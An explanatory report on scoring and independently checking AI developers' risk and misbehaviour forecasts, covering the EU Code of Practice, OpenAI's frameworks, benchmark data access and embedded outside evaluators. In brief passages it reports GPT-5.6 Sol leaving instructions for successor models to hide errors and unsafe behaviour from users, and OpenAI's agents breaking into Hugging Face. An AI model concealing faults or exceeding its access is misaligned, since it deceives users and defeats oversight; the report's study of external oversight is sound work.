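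For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

The Code's requirements amount to partial registration. Within five business days of confirming its framework or any update to it, a company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. Each update needs a date, a version number and a list of changes. The AI Office could therefore see whether a company had quietly moved its forecast from, say, 2027 to 2029.

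But none of the Code's ten commitments requires anyone to score the forecasts. A company must reassess its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, but only to check that its methods are adequate and that it has followed them. It must also use its best efforts to gather information after release that could improve its timeline estimates. The closest requirement to scoring is that safety margins allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company would find it hard to do this properly without comparing its earlier assessments with what happened, but the Code provides no method for the comparison and does not require the company to report it.

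Some permitted forecasts could not be scored properly, such as a company's statement that it expects to reach the next tier "between 2027 and 2031" without saying how likely this is. A forecast that gave a 30% chance of reaching it within a year could be scored, but a company that made one such forecast a year for each of four risk categories would have only four results a year, and these might not be independent.

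The public may never see the estimates. Companies have to publish a summary of the framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information, which could easily include the date when a company expects to have a much more capable model.

Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission discussed structured forecasting methods with the signatories at the third meeting of a joint taskforce, and was considering combined forecasts for the whole industry. The AI Office could compare each company's estimate with a combined forecast, but it would also need to score the estimates separately to find out which companies forecast well.

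When the taskforce met again on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that companies' monitoring after release can include analysis of how people actually use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Regulators would need such data to check a forecast like OpenAI's of model misbehaviour.

### What the companies' own frameworks ask for

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a summary of its framework under the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the highest tier can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The chapter on assessing risks gives no date by which OpenAI expects its models to reach a higher tier, although the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may include one.

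The summary also makes it hard to say when such a forecast has come true. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, but it makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the date of the decision a poor measure of when the capability appeared.

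OpenAI also has an older, separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, certain restrictions in an earlier version applied if a model reached "critical" risk or if OpenAI forecast that it would. The post also says that many of AI companies' safety promises were too vague for writing forecasting questions about whether the companies would keep them. For example, it was unclear what OpenAI would have to do to "focus our efforts" on solving safety problems.

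In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its Astra model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, and the company paused some of its work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after further tests, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level. The warning was useful because it led to precautions before the company was sure. But it can't be scored as a forecast, because "might" gives no probability and is consistent with either result. OpenAI also made both the forecast and the final judgement.

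The other two companies' policies have used forecasts mainly to decide when to test again. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions in force that November as 2.2 for Anthropic and 3.0 for Google DeepMind. Under Anthropic's policy, staff were to forecast informally whether further training and better elicitation would improve test results before the next full round of testing. Google DeepMind's policy used early-warning tests, with alert thresholds meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before its next test. Neither policy required the company to register these forecasts with an outsider, score them or publish them. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the provisions described here may have changed.

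Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds it had set. A simple improvement would be to require staff, before they test whether a model crosses a threshold, to state the probability that it will.

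## When the developer is also the forecaster

Even if OpenAI required its staff to state, before a test, the probability that a model will cross a safety threshold, the company would still choose the test, run it, judge the result and decide whether to publish the forecast. It controlled all of these steps when it forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour. The table compares that case with three schemes from other fields.

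| Power | GPT-5.4 forecasts | Protein contest (CASP) | Euro NCAP head tests | Bank backtests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the quantity | OpenAI | Organisers and assessors | Euro NCAP | Basel Committee |
| Holding the data | OpenAI | Laboratories that measured the proteins | Test laboratory | Bank |
| Grading | OpenAI | Outside assessors | Test laboratory | Bank |
| Amending the forecast | OpenAI, in dated filings | Nobody after the deadline | Nobody after the draw | Nobody; each forecast lasts a day |
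| Changing the product | OpenAI | Nobody | Only laboratory staff, during tests | Bank, by trading |
| Publishing | OpenAI | Organisers and assessors | Euro NCAP | Bank and supervisor |

A bank has nearly as many of these powers as OpenAI had, but its supervisor can examine the bank's records and raise its capital requirement. Nobody outside OpenAI had similar authority over the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

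### Choosing what to forecast

A company that chooses what to forecast can pick a quantity it expects to predict well. OpenAI, for example, decided which coding problems its GPT-4 forecast would cover and which graph to publish. It may have had good reasons for each choice, but readers can't tell how the forecasts would have looked if it had chosen differently.

Euro NCAP removes this freedom by using one measure of head injury for every car and drawing the test points at random. An outside body could likewise tell AI developers which behaviours to forecast, but it would miss some that matter. For example, few outsiders would have thought to list calculator hacking before OpenAI described it. A developer might also train its model to avoid only the listed behaviours.

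As a compromise, the developer could hand over its full internal list of behaviours, and the outside body could pick which ones to forecast. This would take very little effort, but the developer could still leave an awkward behaviour off the list.

### Holding the data

OpenAI's o3 set a record in December 2024 on FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI. The benchmark led to a dispute because OpenAI held the answers to a test of its own model. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

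OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owned them and could see the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

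Nothing Epoch has published suggests that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from the answers without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, though it would own the problems and see the questions. A set this small can reveal only large distortions. Suppose a model solves 60 of 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has (24%) and 7 of the 50 whose solutions it lacks (14%). If the two sets were equally hard and having the solutions had not helped OpenAI, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

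Keeping problems secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find, because fewer people can check. In June 2026, more than a year and a half after the launch, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

For a benchmark, the main cost of independence is paying someone other than the developer to write new problems. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Independence is harder to achieve when forecasting misbehaviour in public use, because the answers are in users' private conversations. CASP can leave its answers with the laboratories that measured them, but no outside laboratory records what ChatGPT tells its users. Forecasts from the public WildChat collection were less accurate than those from private data. An outside body could protect users' privacy by sending OpenAI a grader and receiving only the counts,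 but it would have to trust OpenAI to run the grader on the right conversations.

### Grading replies and amending forecasts

A grader's consistent errors largely cancel out when OpenAI compares its forecasts with the outcomes, but not when a regulator wants to know how many harmful replies people received.

CASP uses outside assessors, and an AI developer could likewise let outsiders check its grader by hand. They could easily check for false alarms, since at 20 flagged replies per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 contains only 140, which one person could read in a day or two. Missed incidents take much longer to find. If the grader misses as many incidents as it catches, a person would have to read about 5,000 unflagged replies to find one, or about 83 hours of reading at a minute each. A second grader from another company would be faster, though it might miss some of the same incidents.

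Outside graders also need supervision. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, which it defines as organisations that hide some or all of how they test models. It includes Chatbot Arena among them and warns that models can overfit to the kinds of question popular there. An outside grader for misbehaviour could create the same problem if developers learned what it tends to miss.

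Amendments are easier to deal with. OpenAI could amend its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the measurement window had closed, whereas CASP sets a deadline. A strict deadline would make an AI developer stand by a forecast even after finding a bug in the software that produced it, which would waste information. With almost no extra work, the developer could instead register every version and publish a score for each, with the first as the main result.

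### Changing the model after the forecast

Like car makers and banks, AI developers want forecasts partly so that they can act on them, but acting on a forecast can make it wrong.

In an invented case, two teams forecast how often a new model will give dangerous medical advice. Team A forecasts 20 incidents per 100,000 replies, which is correct for the model as it stands. Team B forecasts 10. The company believes Team A and adds a filter that blocks half of the dangerous replies. In the next 100,000 replies, the grader finds 10 incidents.

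Team A's forecast is now off by a factor of two, and Team B's is exactly right. Their likelihood losses are 105.2 and 102.1, which means that a count of 10 was more than 20 times as probable under Team B's forecast. But Team B was wrong about the model, because users would have received twice as much dangerous advice if the company had believed Team B and done nothing.

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a mathematical account of such forecasts, which they called performative prediction. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises it, predictions that inform decisions change the distribution of outcomes they were meant to predict. Let D(f) be the distribution of outcomes when people act on a forecast f. The performative risk of f is

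PR(f) = average loss of f on outcomes drawn from D(f)

Ordinary scoring assumes that a forecast doesn't change the distribution of outcomes. A forecast is performatively stable if, once people have acted on it, no other forecast would fit the resulting outcomes better.

Sometimes no forecast would stay correct once the company acted on it. Suppose the company adds the filter whenever the forecast is 15 or more, and the filter lowers the rate from 20 to 10. Any forecast of 15 or more would then be too high, and any lower forecast would be too low.

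Now suppose the filter gets stricter as the forecast f rises, blocking a share f/40 of the dangerous replies. The rate is then 20 × (1 - f/40), or 20 - f/2, which equals f when f is about 13.3. If the team began with a forecast of 20 and replaced it each month with the latest rate, its forecasts would run 20, 10, 15, 12.5, 13.75 and so on, approaching 13.3. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated updating like this converges under certain conditions, including that outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast.

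The stable forecast comes true but is less useful here, because users receive a third more dangerous replies than they do after the forecast of 20, which led the company to block half of such replies.

Calibration does not solve the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated against the outcomes it helps to cause and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if forecasting a 50% chance of an event made it happen half the time, while forecasting 0% prevented it, both forecasts would be calibrated, but the first would have a much worse average score.

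A forecast can also help make itself true. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, the standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices, which changed how traders behaved until prices came to resemble the model's. An AI developer could do this deliberately. If it had forecast 20 incidents and saw 25 in the first few days, it could tighten a filter until the rate fell to 20. Users would benefit, but the match wouldn't show whether the developer can forecast well.

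### Forecasts that assume a fixed model

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, an action that changes how outcomes arise. This suggests that a forecast should specify the intervention it assumes. Team A could have registered one forecast of 20 per 100,000 for a named version of the model with its current instructions and filters, and another of 10 per 100,000 for the same model with the new filter.

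If the filter works on finished replies, the company can score both forecasts by grading the replies before and after filtering. The count would be 20 before filtering and 10 after, so Team A would get the credit it deserved.

Under the Basel standards, banks similarly compare their value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts with both the actual trading result and a hypothetical one, calculated as though the bank had kept the previous day's positions. The hypothetical result tests the forecast on the positions it covered, even if the bank soon sold them.

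A conditional forecast is harder to score if the company retrains the model or rewrites its instructions, because the version in the forecast then has no real users. The company could keep a small random group of users on the old version, but that would be hard to justify if the potential harms are serious. It could also replay recent conversations with the old version, though OpenAI's simulator caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4.

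Cancelling a forecast whenever the developer later changes the model would bias the record, although it would be the simplest option. Developers are more likely to change a model after an alarming forecast, so the forecasts left to score would be mostly reassuring.

Grading replies before filtering is also imperfect, because a user whose request fails may rephrase it and try again, which adds dangerous replies that would not have existed without the filter.

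### Deciding what to publish

Even a sound forecast and a fair measurement can mislead if the company publishes them only when it likes the result. Medicine has the most evidence on how a sponsor's interest relates to published findings. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, examined 48 earlier analyses comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that Cochrane found industry-sponsored studies were more likely to find that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 analyses of more than 8,000 trials and reached much the same results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

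More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding (odds ratio 2.9, 95% interval 1.5 to 5.4). Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with an available protocol and 84% of those without one.

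These comparisons do not prove that sponsors distorted the results. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier work suggests that the drug will succeed, and successful trials may attract more citations. But a sponsor can also compare its drug with a weak rival treatment or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and blinding the patients and doctors would not prevent either.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to beat it about 64% of the time.

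Some of this gain is real, because the company can release the best of ten different versions, and the rest is luck. The best of ten scores drawn at random from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So if ten identical copies of a model had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, picking the highest would add about 15 points without improving the model. The researchers confirmed on the live site that a company could gain by submitting identical or nearly identical models.

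Independent forecasters can inherit this bias. Pimpale and colleagues, for instance, used Chatbot Arena ratings to predict scores on other benchmarks. A developer could also register ten forecasts privately and publish only the most accurate.

Some scientific journals address selective publication by accepting a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. An outside body could similarly agree in advance to publish every score for a developer's registered forecasts. The developer might object that some scores would reveal an unreleased product or help people misuse the model. The outside body could publish the first kind after a short delay. For the second, it could withhold the sensitive details but still publish the size of the error.

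### Why developers should still make forecasts

Developers still have good reasons to make forecasts themselves. They have access to the unreleased model, recent conversations and the model's private reasoning, all of which improve the forecasts. They can also act on a warning before release, when an outside forecaster may not know that the model exists.

Developers sometimes publish results that count against them. Williams and colleagues reported that their main hypothesis had failed, and corrected errors that had made their method look better. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not suppress every unfavourable finding, but much weaker evidence about what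 share of them it publishes, because nobody outside the company knows how many there are.

In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI gives "protections against self-confirmation" as one reason to use outside checks.

Rival developers can test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, but it saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. A rival has the skills and a motive to find faults, but it may hold back if it expects the same treatment in return. In this case, neither company tested the other's models before release.

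### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A more ambitious arrangement places outside evaluators inside the company. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "embed" independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

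Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against commercial ties of this kind. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a business relationship with Anthropic to protect.

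The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

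On 15 October Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR, which has six staff working inside the company. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need approval to publish.

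OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the terms for three of the embedded teams.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
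| May see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed models, code, training data and test results; employees chosen by OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and transcripts |
| May publish | Findings without a veto, subject to narrow redactions that METR can criticise publicly | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can remove confidential evidence | Its own report, subject to redactions and with nothing about internal-only models |

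Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet Altman's promise.

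Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR story. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) had already reported in October that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

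Outside researchers also need enough time to make good use of their access. The three who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

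METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an early sign that deep access can produce public disagreement. For the review, published on 5 November, METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

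None of the assignments OpenAI has announced involves scoring its forecasts. Apollo Research comes closest in principle. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and a registered misbehaviour rate is such a claim. An embedded evaluator could hold the forecast and the grader's instructions before release, sample conversations afterwards, run the grader on the company's own computers so that the conversations stay there, and publish the forecast's error. But the evaluator would need access to customer data, which Anthropic withholds even from METR.
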